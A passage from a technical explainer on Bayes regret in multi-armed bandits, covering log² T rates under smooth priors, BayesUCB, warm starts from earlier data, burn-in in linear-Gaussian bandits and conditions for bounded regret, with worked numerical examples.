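under every calibrated prior. Bubeck and Liu give Russo and Van Roy's earlier bound as 5 · √(KT log T), so the new one is smaller once T exceeds about 2,500. Both allow the arms to be dependent, so that pulling one may give information about another.

No bound that holds for every prior can have a lower order than √(KT). One possible prior makes a randomly chosen coin better than the rest by a small multiple of √(K/T). The proof of the worst-case lower bound averages over this prior, and it shows that every policy has a Bayes regret of at least √(KT)/20 under it. Such a prior has to change with T, concentrating on narrower gaps as T grows. Other priors allow much less regret, and Bubeck and Liu proved that Thompson sampling's regret can stay bounded for all T if the learner knows the best mean and a lower limit on the gaps.

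A guarantee on Bayes regret is weaker than one that holds on every instance, but it limits how common bad instances can be. Russo and Van Roy point out that Markov's inequality applies, so the prior probability of an instance with at least ten times the Bayes regret is at most one in ten.

### Why a fixed smooth prior gives log² T

Regret can be of order log T on every instance and still grow faster than log T when averaged over a fixed smooth prior. The constant multiplying log T is proportional to 1/Δ, and the average of 1/Δ under such a prior is infinite, because near-ties are not rare enough to offset their large constants.

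If two coins have success probabilities with independent uniform priors, a gap between 0.01 and 0.02 is nearly ten times less likely than one between 0.1 and 0.2, but at a very long horizon it causes about ten times as much regret. The two ranges therefore contribute similar amounts to the Bayes regret. The same is true for ranges of smaller gaps, such as 0.001 to 0.002, down to about 1/√T. For a gap Δ smaller than that, the learner loses at most Δ · T, and all such gaps together add at most 1 to the Bayes regret.

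Integrating (log T)/Δ over gaps from 1/√T to 1 gives

log T · ∫ dΔ/Δ = log T · ½ log T = ½ log² T

One factor of log T in log² T comes from learning on each instance, and the other comes from the number of scales of the gap Δ at which arms can be nearly tied. The algorithm needs less certainty when the gap is small, so log(TΔ²) should replace log T inside the integral over Δ, which reduces the result to ¼ log² T.

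The constant depends on the prior and the reward distributions. For the two uniform coins, the probability density of the gap is close to 2 near zero. The regret on a near-tie at success rate p is about 2p(1 − p) · log(TΔ²)/Δ, and 2p(1 − p) averages 1/3. Multiplying 2, 1/3 and ¼ gives a Bayes regret of about

(1/6) · log² T

This leading term is 14 at T = 10,000 and 32 at T = 1,000,000. Bubeck and Liu's bound, which must hold for every prior, is about 2,000 and 20,000 at the same values of T.

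Lai proved in 1987 that log² T is the right order for exponential families. Kaufmann (2016), in *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation*, gives a slightly more general version of the lower bound, for independent arms whose priors have positive densities. The constant multiplying log² T is half the sum, over the arms, of each arm's prior density at the point where it ties with the best of the others. For coins, the density is measured on the log-odds scale. With K uniform coins, the constant is (K − 1)/(2(K + 1)). This is 1/6 for two coins, 0.41 for ten and always below 1/2, so adding more coins to a two-coin problem less than triples the leading term.

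The bound applies to every policy, including the one that is optimal for the prior. It does not need to assume consistency, because averaging over the prior already penalizes policies that neglect a good arm. A smooth prior gives nearly equal density to instances where arm a is slightly worse than the best of the others and instances where it is slightly better, so the average includes the losses from neglecting the arm when it is better. Knowing the prior exactly does not help, because the prior is not enough to determine whether arm a is better or worse in the true instance.

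Lai also found policies that match the lower bound. One is an index policy that uses log(T/N) as its threshold and requires knowing the range of possible means but not the prior. Its Bayes regret has the same leading term as the exactly optimal policy's, so the advantage of knowing the prior is eventually smaller than any fixed multiple of log² T as T grows. Knowing the prior could still reduce regret considerably at ordinary horizons, and Atsidakou and colleagues capture this reduction with bounds that hold at finite T.

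Kaufmann simulated bandits with 5 to 20 coin arms and uniform priors for up to 20,000 rounds, averaging over 50,000 runs. Plotted against log² T, the Bayes regret of every policy tested was close to a straight line, with a shallower slope for Thompson sampling and KL-UCB+ than for KL-UCB. The lines started higher with more arms, so the number of arms still matters at these horizons even though it barely affects the leading term.

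Regret can take a long time to approach Lai's limit if the prior is narrow. Suppose two Gaussian arms with standard deviation 1 have independent priors with the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.01. At T = 10,000, the leading term is about 2,400, but choosing an arm at random in every round gives an average total regret of only 56. The leading term is a good approximation only when T is much larger than the prior strength n0, which is 10,000 here. If the prior's standard deviation instead shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, near-ties remain common and the Bayes regret grows as √T.

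A √T bound can also be useful under a fixed prior, because it may be smaller than a logarithmic bound at short horizons. *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit* (2026) gives a √T bound for Thompson sampling with linked arms. The width of the prior mainly affects a separate burn-in term in that bound.

### The exactly optimal policy and the Gittins index

A learner could find the policy with the lowest Bayes regret by working backwards from the last round over every posterior it might reach, but there are usually too many posteriors for this to be practical. In 1979 Gittins showed that the problem splits into one calculation per arm if the arms are independent, the horizon is infinite and rewards are discounted by a constant factor each round. An arm's Gittins index is the fixed reward per round at which the learner would do equally well by taking that reward forever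 or by playing the arm first, with the option to switch to the fixed reward at any time. Under Gittins's conditions, playing the arm with the highest index in each round is optimal.

With a finite horizon and no discounting, the Gittins index strategy is no longer Bayes-optimal in general, but a finite-horizon version comes close. For two coins with uniform priors on their biases and horizons up to 70, Kaufmann found its Bayes regret almost indistinguishable from the optimum. Lattimore (2015) proved in *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* that, with Gaussian rewards and a flat prior, the finite-horizon index strategy has regret of order log T on a fixed instance and √(KT log T) in the worst case. For two arms, the exactly Bayes-optimal policy has the same guarantees.

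### Which rate applies

| What stays fixed as T grows | Rate for a good policy | Who should care |
|---|---|---|
| One instance, with all its gaps | log T | Someone facing one long-running problem with clear differences between arms |
| The number of arms; the gaps may shrink | √(KT) | Someone who needs a guarantee for a known horizon, whatever the instance |
| A smooth prior with independent arms | log² T | Someone facing many problems from the same source |
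| The number of arms; the prior may change but stays calibrated | At most of order √(KT) | Someone who trusts the prior but cannot rule out many near-ties |

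## How much early regret can a calibrated prior save?

A prior worth n0 observations can replace about n0 pulls of an inferior arm if the prior is centred near that arm's true mean. The number of pulls needed to rule the arm out grows with log T while n0 stays fixed, so the saving matters most at short horizons.

### BayesUCB

An optimistic learner can use a prior by taking its upper bounds from the posterior. BayesUCB plays the arm with the highest posterior quantile, a value that the arm's mean exceeds with only a small posterior probability. Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier introduced it in *On Bayesian Upper Confidence Bounds for Bandit Problems* (2012) and proved that it attains the Lai–Robbins constant for Bernoulli arms.

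Kaufmann later proved the same for a slight variant of the index in one-parameter exponential families, under a large class of priors. On a fixed instance, two learners with different priors from this class have the same ratio of regret to log T as T grows to infinity. Any advantage of the better prior must therefore come from terms that grow more slowly than log T.

Atsidakou and colleagues worked out a bound that contains such a term. For Gaussian rewards, their version of the index is the posterior mean plus a margin C, where

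C = σ · √(2 log(1/δ) / (n0 + N))

and δ is a small error probability, here 1/T. This is the familiar margin for Gaussian rewards with n0 added to the number of pulls N.

Suppose that every arm's true mean lies within its margin of the posterior mean. As in the proof for UCB1, the learner can then play an inferior arm only if its gap Δ is at most 2C. Squaring both sides and solving for N gives

N ≤ 8σ² log T / Δ² − n0

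apart from rounding. If the right-hand side is negative, the learner never plays the arm while the intervals hold.

In the running example at T = 10,000, the upper bound on pulls of arm 2 is 295 without a prior and 285 with n0 = 10. Both are far above the 74 pulls in the Lai–Robbins formula. A learner's actual count can lie anywhere below these bounds, so lowering the bound by 10 does not prove that the learner makes 10 fewer pulls.

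The proof assumes that the intervals contain the true means, and it needs a calibrated prior to justify this. The posterior mean is pulled towards the prior mean, so an interval can miss the true mean quite often on a particular instance. But if the prior is calibrated, each arm's true mean follows the posterior distribution given any history, so an interval misses with probability at most 2δ in any round, averaged over instances. The proof therefore bounds Bayes regret, and the reduction in the bound is n0 times the sum of the inferior arms' gaps, averaged over the prior.

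For coins with a Beta(α, β) prior, the same argument gives

N ≤ 2 log T / Δ² − (α + β + 1)

The discount is the strength of the prior, α + β, plus one.

### Easier instances or better information

Changing a calibrated prior changes both the learner's information and the population of instances it faces, and either change can lower Bayes regret. Atsidakou and colleagues separated the two effects by proving a Bayes regret bound for a version of UCB1 that ignores the prior.

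For both policies, the leading term is log² T multiplied by a factor that measures how often arms are nearly tied. With two Gaussian arms whose prior means differ by D and whose prior standard deviations are both s, this factor is proportional to

exp(−D² / (4s²)) / s

For D = 1, the expression is 0.07 at s = 0.25, 0.86 at s = 0.71 and 0.47 at s = 2. Near-ties are rare when the prior is narrow, because the favoured arm's mean is almost always higher by about 1. They are also fairly rare when the prior is wide, because the gaps are usually large. A less informative prior can therefore accompany lower Bayes regret. UCB1 benefits when near-ties are rare, just as BayesUCB does.

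The value of the prior is the difference in regret between the two policies. In the bounds, it appears as a subtracted term proportional to n0 / log T, which vanishes as T grows. This is partly because the proof applies the discount only to gaps below 1/√(log T). Atsidakou and colleagues point out that no finite-horizon logarithmic lower bounds on Bayes regret exist, so it remains open how much of the improvement every learner with that prior could achieve.

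Their simulations, with ten Gaussian arms, 1,000 rounds and 10,000 runs, suggest that an informative prior does reduce regret at short horizons. The first arm had a prior mean of 1 and the other nine had prior means of 0, initially with a prior standard deviation of 1. BayesUCB's regret stayed below UCB1's and fell as the prior narrowed or the first arm's expected lead grew.

A second set of simulations varied the number of arms, the noise, the prior width and the first arm's lead, with 1,000 runs for each combination. BayesUCB had the lower regret in all 81 combinations. The priors carried as much information as 1/16 to 16 observations per arm. They all favoured the first arm, by between 0.5 and 2, so the tests don't show how much a prior that treats all arms alike would save.

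### The saving in the running example

Suppose the learner starts with a prior equivalent to 10 observations of each arm, centred on the true means of 0.5 and 0. This prior saves the learner 10 pulls of arm 2, each of which would have added 0.5 to the regret, so it reduces regret by 5. The table shows the Lai–Robbins formula, 4 log T, minus this saving. The formula is used here as a benchmark, not a strict minimum at each horizon.

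| Rounds T | Regret without the prior | Regret with the prior | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18.4 | 13.4 | 27% |
| 10,000 | 36.8 | 31.8 | 14% |
| 1,000,000 | 55.3 | 50.3 | 9% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 82.9 | 77.9 | 6% |

A stronger prior postpones the logarithmic growth. If it is equivalent to 100 observations, it replaces all the required observations of arm 2 until log T reaches 100 × 0.125 = 12.5, at about T = 268,000. After that, regret grows at the usual rate of 4 log T.

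### Where the prior mean has to lie

The table assumes that the prior mean of arm 2 is exactly right. A rough calculation made here, which is not a published theorem, shows what happens when it is not. Let b be the distance by which the prior mean lies above the inferior arm's true mean. Fix the average of the arm's rewards at its true value, and suppose that the learner stops playing the arm when its index falls to μ⋆:

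μ(a) + n0 · b / (n0 + N) + σ · √(2 log T / (n0 + N)) = μ⋆

Solving for N and keeping the leading terms for large T, the prior changes the number of pulls by about

n0 · (2b/Δ − 1)

The −1 is the discount from before. The other term comes from the extra pulls needed to lower the arm's index when a prior mean that is too high has raised it. The factor of 2 comes from the square root in the margin, because shrinking the margin by 1% takes about 2% more observations. Thompson sampling leads to the same equation because its chance of drawing a value above μ⋆ falls to roughly 1/T at the same point.

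Multiplying the number of pulls saved by the gap gives the regret saved. This equals 2 · n0 times the distance from the inferior arm's prior mean up to the midpoint between its true mean and μ⋆. If the prior mean lies above the midpoint, the prior adds regret.

In the running example the midpoint is 0.25. With n0 = 10 and T = 10,000, solving the equation numerically gives these changes:

- A prior mean of 0 for arm 2 saves 10 pulls.
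- A prior mean of 0.25 saves 0.3 of a pull.
- A prior mean of 0.5 adds 9 pulls.

A prior that gives both arms a mean of 0.25 saves almost no regret, even though it is centred correctly on their average and counts for 10 observations of each. It does not indicate which arm is better, so the algorithm still has to pull arm 2 to find out.

With more arms, a common prior mean can help. Suppose one arm has mean 0.5, nine have mean 0, and all ten have a prior mean of 0.05, the average of their true means. This prior mean is 0.2 below 0.25, the midpoint between the best arm's mean and the others', so the prior reduces regret by about 4 on each inferior arm and 36 in total. That is 11% of the 332 given by the Lai–Robbins formula for the nine arms at T = 10,000. The prior is useful here because most arms are poor and its mean is close to theirs.

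The same rule gives the average saving from a calibrated prior on two Gaussian arms with equal prior variances. Whatever the true gap between the arms, the midpoint of their true means is, on average, the midpoint of their prior means. If the prior means differ by D, the prior therefore reduces regret by about n0 · D on instances where the favoured arm is better and increases it by about n0 · D where it is worse. For n0 = 10, σ = 1 and D = 0.5, the favoured arm is better on 87% of instances, so the average saving is about 3.7, compared with 5 when the prior means are exactly right.

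If D = 0, the average saving in this calculation is zero. The discount in Atsidakou and colleagues' theorem is n0 times the average gap, which is 3.6 for the same n0 and σ. The difference shows that a prior can improve a regret guarantee without reducing average regret by the same amount. The calculation ignores noise and assumes that the learner already knows the best arm's mean, so it probably understates how much a prior helps in the first few rounds, when a single unlucky reward can mislead a learner without one.

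### Earlier data from the same arms

Stored rewards from the same instance make a more dependable warm start than a prior about similar instances. HUCB1, which Shivaswamy and Joachims introduced in *Multi-armed Bandit Problems with History* (2012), adapts UCB1 to include them. Suppose that the learner has m(a) earlier rewards from arm a, drawn from the same distribution as the new ones. Cheung and Lyu (2024), in *Leveraging (Biased) Information*, give the order of HUCB1's regret as

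Σ max( log T / Δ(a) − m(a) · Δ(a), 0 )

where the sum runs over the inferior arms. Each earlier pull of an inferior arm replaces one new pull and saves its gap.

This agrees with the midpoint rule. The average of m earlier rewards equals the arm's true mean in expectation, so b averages zero. In the running example, ten earlier rewards from each arm give starting means that differ by 0.5 on average. Earlier data from the instance itself therefore separate the arms on average, which a prior for the whole population may not do.

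The constants hidden in such bounds can be large. The explicit bound for MIN-UCB, Cheung and Lyu's policy, is about 4,980 − m pulls of arm 2 in the running example at T = 10,000. On its own, this bound would be weak evidence for a saving of 10 pulls.

A lower bound provides the missing half of the argument. Cheung and Lyu considered Gaussian rewards with variance 1 and any policy whose regret is at most C · T^p on every instance, for some constant C and some p between 0 and 1. If the earlier and new rewards have the same distribution, then for every ε between 0 and 1 the regret is at least

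Σ [ 2(1 − p)/(1 + ε)² · log T / Δ(a) − m(a) · Δ(a) + κ(a) ]

where κ(a) depends on neither T nor m(a). For small p and ε, the first term approaches the Lai–Robbins formula. The earlier data enter only through m(a) · Δ(a), with a coefficient of exactly 1. No policy in this class can use ten earlier pulls to lower the bound by more than ten gaps.

In the click-rate example, 1,000 earlier displays of the worse advert would save about 10 of the 44 clicks in the leading term. This share is large because the gap is small compared with the number of earlier displays the learner can have on record. This assumes that the click rates have not changed. Biased earlier data can mislead the learner and need separate treatment.

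On the hardest instance for each horizon, the same data help much less. With m earlier rewards from each of K arms, Cheung and Lyu's upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret agree, up to a logarithmic factor, on the order

√(KT) / √(1 + mK/T)

For two arms and T = 10,000, having m = 10 earlier pulls per arm lowers worst-case regret by only 0.1%. The reduction reaches about 30% when m = T/K, which here is 5,000 pulls per arm. The gap between arms that causes the most regret shrinks as T grows, so each pull that the earlier data replace would have added less regret.

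### Which earlier pulls are worth most

A company that tests several designs on a small group before launch can choose how to divide the trial among them. *On the Benefits of Free Exploration for Regret Minimization in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Hou, Zhong and Tan, 2026) studies this problem. The learner first has a number of free rounds, in which it collects rewards without incurring regret. After that, every pull of an inferior arm adds to its regret.

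A consistent policy provably must still pull each inferior arm about log T / KL times in total, counting the free pulls. Each free pull of an arm therefore reduces regret by the arm's gap until the arm reaches that number, and further free pulls save nothing. The coefficient of log T in the regret falls only if the number of free pulls grows in proportion to log T.

A learner that knew all the means would use its free rounds on the worst arm first, then the second worst, and so on. Suppose we add a third arm with mean 0.4 to the running example. At T = 10,000, the arm with gap 0.5 needs 74 pulls and the arm with gap 0.1 needs 1,842. The ideal division of 100 free rounds gives 74 to the arm with gap 0.5 and 26 to the arm with gap 0.1, which saves 39 units of regret. Splitting the rounds evenly over all three arms saves 20, because pulling the best arm saves nothing and the arm with gap 0.1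 gets about 33 rounds instead of 26.

The learner does not know which arm is worst, so Hou and colleagues' policy first samples all the arms equally. Once an arm has clearly fallen behind, the policy keeps pulling it until its count reaches an estimate of log T / KL, with a safety margin. A trial that only has to find the best arm would usually drop the poor arm instead. Here the extra evidence against that arm keeps the learner from returning to it later, once pulls count toward regret.

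When the budget is too small to tell the arms apart, sampling them equally still provides part of the benefit. Hou and colleagues showed that when every arm is either good or bad, their policy saves at least the ideal amount times the proportion of bad arms.

### Burn-in with linked arms

A vague prior adds regret when rewards can be very large or very small, because the learner has to find the rough scale of the rewards before it can compare arms in detail. The regret from this phase is called burn-in regret.

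Zhu, Duchi and Van Roy calculated this price in *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit*. Each arm is a vector a with d coordinates and length at most r, and its mean reward is the inner product of a with an unknown vector θ. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The prior for θ is Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ0. Its trace, Tr(Σ0), is the sum of the prior variances of the d coordinates. Apart from logarithmic factors, the Bayes regret of Thompson sampling is at most of order

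σ · d · √T + d · r · √Tr(Σ0)

The typical length of θ is about √Tr(Σ0), so a badly chosen arm loses about r · √Tr(Σ0) in a round. The burn-in term amounts to one such loss for each of the d directions. The prior's spread does not multiply √T here, whereas it did in earlier bounds, such as a 2020 result by Kalkanli and Özgür of order d · √(T · (σ² + r² · Tr(Σ0))).

The case of a single arm shows why the terms add. With a calibrated prior, Thompson sampling's expected loss in a round is at most a logarithmic factor times the posterior standard deviation of the played arm's mean. After N pulls, that standard deviation is σ/√(n0 + N). The table sums this standard deviation over 10,000 pulls with σ = 1 and compares the total with the multiplicative form, 2 · √(T · (σ² + s²)), where s is the prior standard deviation.

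| Prior standard deviation s | Prior strength n0 | Sum of posterior standard deviations | Multiplicative form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 209 | 2,010 |
| 1 | 1 | 199 | 283 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 181 | 201 |

With the widest prior, the first pull contributes 10 to the sum. It also cuts the posterior standard deviation from 10 to about 1, the scale of the noise, so the prior has little effect after that. In the multiplicative form, however, the initial uncertainty counts in all 10,000 rounds.

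The full proof splits the rounds in the same way for linked arms. In rounds where the played arm's posterior variance is at most twice the noise variance, a standard argument bounds the accumulated uncertainty by a term of order √T. In rounds where the variance is larger, each pull removes a substantial part of the prior's uncertainty. The learner can remove that uncertainty only once, so the total contribution of these rounds depends on Σ0, not on T.

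No policy can avoid the burn-in. Suppose that the arms include every vector of length r and that each coordinate of θ has prior standard deviation s. Zhu, Duchi and Van Roy's lower bound then implies that after d − 1 rounds every policy has a Bayes regret of at least

r · s · √d · (d − 1) / (2π)

which is 158 for d = 100 and r = s = 1. Each reward reduces the uncertainty along only one direction. After t rounds at least d − t directions therefore remain as uncertain as they were under the prior, and the learner cannot yet aim its choice along them. The upper and lower bounds on burn-in match here up to constants and logarithms.

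A second lower bound covers the long run. For the same arms and prior, every policy has a Bayes regret of at least

√(2/π) · (d − 1) · σ · √T − σ² · d^(3/2) / (r · s)

The subtracted term limits what a narrow prior can achieve. It equals n0 · r · s · d^(3/2), where n0 = σ²/(r²s²) is the prior strength for an arm of length r. Like the discount in the K-armed problem, it is proportional to n0 for a given reward scale and does not grow with T. For d = 10, r = σ = 1 and s = 0.1, it is 316, which is 44% of the first term at T = 10,000 and 4% at T = 1,000,000.

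Bayes regret grows as √T in this problem even though the prior is fixed and smooth. The arms form a continuous set, so some arms are always only slightly worse than the best, and the learner has to keep refining its choice among them. The log² T rate from the previous section applies to a fixed number of separate arms.

### A prior on which arm is best

An earlier bound seems to contradict the additive result, because in it the prior multiplies √T. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, measured the learner's initial uncertainty by the entropy of the best arm. If q(a) is the prior probability that arm a is best, the entropy is

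H = Σ q(a) · log(1/q(a))

It is zero when the learner knows the best arm and log K when all K arms are equally likely to be best. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a calibrated prior, Thompson sampling satisfies

Bayes regret ≤ √(H · d · T / 2)

where d is the dimension of the linear problem, or K for separate arms.

The proof uses the information ratio, which Russo and Van Roy defined as the square of the expected loss in a round divided by the expected reduction in the entropy of the best arm. If this ratio never exceeds Γ, a round can have a large expected loss only if it also provides a lot of information about the best arm. The entropy starts at H, so the total reduction cannot exceed H. The total expected loss is largest when this reduction is spread evenly over the T rounds, which gives a bound of √(Γ · H · T). Dong and Van Roy note in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson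 Sampling with Many Actions* (2018) that this general form holds for any algorithm and any problem of this kind. For Thompson sampling in the linear problem, Γ is at most d/2.

With two arms and T = 10,000, the regret bound is 83 if each arm is equally likely to be best. It falls to 57 if one arm is best with probability 0.9 and to 24 if that probability is 0.99. These proportional reductions are the same at every horizon.

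*The Value of Mechanistic Priors in Sequential Decision Making* (Shufaro, Benor and Mannor, 2026) gives a lower bound of the same form that matches up to a factor of √(log K), and applies it to priors that come from a scientific model. The model recommends an arm before the first round, which reduces H by the information the recommendation carries about the best arm. Regret then scales with the square root of the remaining entropy.

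Their example is dosing the chemotherapy drug 5-fluorouracil, with eight dose levels and 12 treatment cycles. Without a model of the patient's metabolism, the entropy is log 8, or 2.08. They calculate that the model can lower this by at most 0.77, which would reduce the regret bound by a factor of 1.26. That is smaller than the unexplained factor of 1.44 between their upper and lower bounds, so the theory alone cannot establish the gain. In a simulation, the learner without the model had 1.85 times the regret of the learner with it.

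The entropy bound and the additive burn-in result are compatible because they depend on different features of the prior. Multiplying every possible θ by ten doesn't change which arm is best for each θ, so H stays the same, but the burn-in term becomes ten times as large. Shifting the prior mean towards one arm can greatly lower H while leaving the spread Σ0 unchanged.

Russo and Van Roy's theorem also assumes that the scale of the rewards is fixed in advance. If rewards range over an interval of length 10 instead of 1, their bound becomes ten times as large at every horizon. Zhu, Duchi and Van Roy showed that this scaling is looser than necessary for Gaussian problems, where a larger scale need only add a burn-in term to the bound.

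The other difference is what stays fixed as T grows. The entropy bound covers every prior with a given H, including the horizon-dependent priors that make a √T rate necessary for separate arms. Under one fixed prior on finitely many arms with rewards between 0 and 1, a good policy's Bayes regret eventually falls below any multiple of √T. The bound is then far above the actual regret, so a prior with a quarter of the entropy halves the bound but does not necessarily halve the regret at a billion rounds.

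## When can prior knowledge remove the logarithm altogether?

A prior removes the logarithm only if it rules out the instances that force the learner to keep testing inferior arms. Otherwise, the learner has to know more as the horizon grows.

### The instances that matter

The Lai–Robbins bound relies on alternative instances in which one of the inferior arms is changed to be the best and every other arm stays the same, so only pulls of that arm provide evidence against such an instance.

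Suppose the learner knows that arm 1 has mean 0.5 and that arm 2 has mean 0 or 1, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. If its prior gives arm 2 a one-in-a-million chance of having mean 1, Thompson sampling first tries arm 2 after about a million rounds on average. If the mean is 0, it loses almost nothing over 10,000 rounds, but over much longer horizons its regret still grows as log T, with the same constant as under an even prior. If the prior probability is exactly zero, the learner never tries arm 2, so its regret is zero if the mean is 0 and 0.5 · T if the mean is 1.

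A Gaussian prior, however narrow, gives some probability to every range of means, so it leaves the rate and the constant as they were.

When arms are linked, several arms may provide evidence against the same rival instance. Jun and Zhang (2020), in *Crush Optimism with Pessimism*, state the general bound, due to Graves and Lai. Call an allowed instance a competitor if it leaves the best arm's mean unchanged but makes another arm best. The learner plays each inferior arm a about γ(a) · log T times, where the numbers γ(a) make

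Σ γ(a) · Δ(a)

as small as possible while keeping Σ γ(a) · KL(a) at least 1 for every competitor. Here KL(a) is the divergence between arm a's distributions on the true instance and on the competitor. If there are no competitors, the minimum is zero. With finitely many allowed instances, a policy can then keep its regret bounded for all T.

### Known best mean and known gap

Suppose the learner in the running example knows that one arm has mean 0.5 and the other has mean 0, but not which is which. The only other allowed instance swaps the two means. Arm 1's mean differs between the two instances, so its rewards now provide evidence too.

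Lai and Robbins showed in 1984 that regret can stay bounded in this case. *Bounded regret in stochastic multi-armed bandits* (Bubeck, Perchet and Rigollet, 2013) gave a simple policy with an explicit bound. The learner first pulls each arm once. From then on, it plays the arm with the higher average if that average is above the midpoint of the two known means, and otherwise plays both arms once.

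For noise with standard deviation 1, the average of n rewards is on the wrong side of the midpoint with probability at most exp(−nΔ²/8). Summed over all n, these probabilities come to at most 8/Δ². The learner plays the inferior arm after the first round only if that arm's average is too high or the best arm's is too low. In the second case it also plays the best arm, which makes the same error less likely next time. Each type of error therefore causes at most 8/Δ² wrong pulls, however long play continues, and

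R(T) ≤ Δ + 16/Δ

This bound is 32.5 in the running example at every horizon. Bubeck and colleagues also showed that every policy has regret of at least 1/(4Δ) on one of the two instances over a long horizon, so the bound's dependence on the gap is correct up to a constant factor.

With Gaussian rewards, we can calculate the smallest possible regret directly because every pull is equally informative. The best policy plays whichever arm looks better on the evidence so far. Adding up its error probabilities over all rounds gives a regret of about 2/Δ, or 4 in the running example, whereas the Lai–Robbins formula gives 37 at T = 10,000 and keeps growing with T.

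### Why Thompson sampling stops exploring

Bubeck and Liu treated the same knowledge as a prior that gives each of the two instances probability one half. They proved that Thompson sampling then satisfies

R(T) ≤ Δ + 578/Δ

for all T. The bound applies to each instance separately, not just on average over the prior.

Let arm 1 be the better arm and t the number of rounds so far, with N1 and N2 pulls of the two arms. Write e1 for the amount by which arm 1's average falls short of its true mean, and e2 for the amount by which arm 2's average exceeds its own. Bayes' rule gives

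P(play arm 2) / P(play arm 1) = exp(−tΔ²/2 + Δ · N1 · e1 + Δ · N2 · e2)

The first term contains t rather than N2, so apart from noise, every round lowers the odds of playing arm 2 by the same factor, whichever arm the learner plays. With independent priors, only plays of arm 2 provide evidence that it is poor, so the learner has to keep playing it.

The proof divides the pulls of arm 2 into four cases.

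| Case | Most pulls of arm 2 it can add |
|---|---|
| Arm 2's average is too high by more than Δ/4 | 32/Δ² |
| Neither average misleads by more than Δ/4 | 4/Δ² |
| Only arm 1's average misleads by more than Δ/4, and arm 1 has had over a quarter of the rounds | 512/Δ² |
| Only arm 1's average misleads by more than Δ/4, and arm 1 has had at most a quarter of the rounds | 30/Δ² |

If neither average is misleading, the probability of playing arm 2 is at most exp(−tΔ²/4), which sums over t to at most 4/Δ². If arm 1 has been pulled many times, a large error in its average is exponentially unlikely. If it has been pulled only a few times, its error has too little weight to cancel the term −tΔ²/2, except with small probability. None of the four sums depends on the horizon. Together they bound the expected number of pulls of arm 2 by 578/Δ², and the compulsory pull at the start adds Δ to the regret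 bound.

The bound is 1,157 in the running example, which exceeds 4 log T at any realistic horizon. Bubeck and Liu did not try to optimise the constant, and Thompson sampling did better than the midpoint policy in a small simulation. For Gaussian rewards, summing the exact probabilities of a wrong pull gives about 2.8/Δ, or a little under 6 in the running example.

Often a learner would know only a lower limit ε on the gaps. If it used ε in place of Δ in the midpoint policy, the regret could rise to order Δ/ε². Bubeck and colleagues avoided this with a threshold at ε/2 below the best mean. When every average is below the threshold, the learner picks an arm at random, with probability inversely proportional to the squared distance between the arm's average and the known best mean. The regret is then at most

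Σ [ Δ(a) + (32/Δ(a)) · log(7/ε) ]

over the inferior arms, for ε up to 1. Bubeck and Liu's version of Thompson sampling for K arms improves the order to (1 + log(Δ(a)/ε))/Δ(a) per arm. An overly cautious ε therefore adds only a logarithm of the ratio between the true gap and ε.

### Knowing only one of the two

A learner in the running example who knows the gap but not the best mean must still rule out the possibility that arm 2 has mean 1 while arm 1 stays at 0.5. This takes log T / 0.5 pulls of arm 2, or 18 at T = 10,000, instead of 74. The regret in the formula falls from 37 to 9 but still grows as log T. Bubeck and colleagues proved a finite-horizon version of this lower bound, in which every policy has regret of at least log(TΔ²/2)/(4Δ) on one of two such instances.

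Knowing only the best mean is more useful. With that knowledge, a policy that Lai and Robbins found in 1984 keeps regret bounded on each instance. The learner can never be certain that arm 1 is best, since its mean might be just below 0.5 while arm 2's is exactly 0.5, but in that case playing arm 1 would lose very little per round.

How the bound depends on the gap is disputed. When the learner knows both quantities in the two-arm problem, the regret multiplied by the gap stays below one constant for every gap up to 1. Bubeck and colleagues stated that knowing only the best mean is not enough to guarantee this. According to their theorem, the regret multiplied by the gap must then reach ½ log(T/139) on some instance, whose gap may depend on T.

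Lattimore and Munos (2014), in *Bounded Regret for Finite-Armed Structured Bandits*, contradicted that theorem's claim of an unavoidable logarithm by constructing a policy for the same instances whose rescaled regret is at most of order log log T. The conflict probably arises because the earlier proof averages the regret itself over the possible gaps, whereas the theorem requires the regret multiplied by the gap. They left open whether the log log T can also be removed, and whether something like the original claim holds for a more symmetric set of instances.

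### Other links between arms

Regret can also stay bounded when the learner knows neither the best mean nor the gap. Lattimore and Munos showed that this happens if, for some ε > 0, the best arm is the same in every allowed instance where that arm's mean is less than ε from its true value. Their policy, UCB-S, keeps all the allowed instances that fit its confidence intervals and plays the arm with the highest mean in any of them. Once the best arm's interval is narrow enough, all the remaining instances have the same best arm, so UCB-S plays it.

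For example, suppose the learner knows that the two means in the running example add up to 0.5. Arm 1 is best whenever its mean is above 0.25, so the condition holds with ε = 0.25. Playing arm 1 is then enough to confirm that it is best.

Whether exploration can stop may depend on which arm is best. Lattimore and Munos describe a company that knows its results without a new form of advertising but not with it. If the advertising is worthwhile, the company learns this by buying it, and its regret stays bounded. If not, the company learns nothing about the advertising in weeks when it doesn't buy it, so it has to keep testing and its regret grows as log T.

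They proved that the company cannot avoid this trade-off. Let the advertising add or subtract 0.5 per round, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. If a policy loses r in total when the advertising is harmful, it must lose at least

(T/4) · exp(−2r) − r

when the advertising is beneficial. A policy that keeps r down to 1 over 10,000 rounds therefore loses at least 337 in the other case. Regret that grows more slowly than log T on the harmful instance implies regret of almost order T on the beneficial one.

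In simulations averaged over 500 runs, UCB-S usually had less regret than ordinary UCB. Ordinary UCB did slightly better in a problem like the advertising one when the unknown arm was worse, because the structure did not help UCB-S there and UCB-S used a wider margin.

Links between arms can also lower the constant without removing the logarithm. Jun and Zhang give an example in which the low rewards of some extra arms encode the best arm's number in binary. Ten of these code arms are enough for 1,024 ordinary arms. An optimistic algorithm never plays the code arms because the problem's known structure rules them out as the best arm, so its regret grows with the number of ordinary arms. A policy that plays them can have regret proportional to the number of code arms.

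Many policies that attain the best constant for linked arms force ever more pulls of every arm as T grows. Jun and Zhang point out that this makes the regret unbounded even when no competitor exists. When only finitely many instances are allowed, their policy avoids these forced pulls, keeping regret bounded where possible and otherwise coming within a constant factor of the optimal logarithmic rate.

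### Earlier data that grow with the horizon

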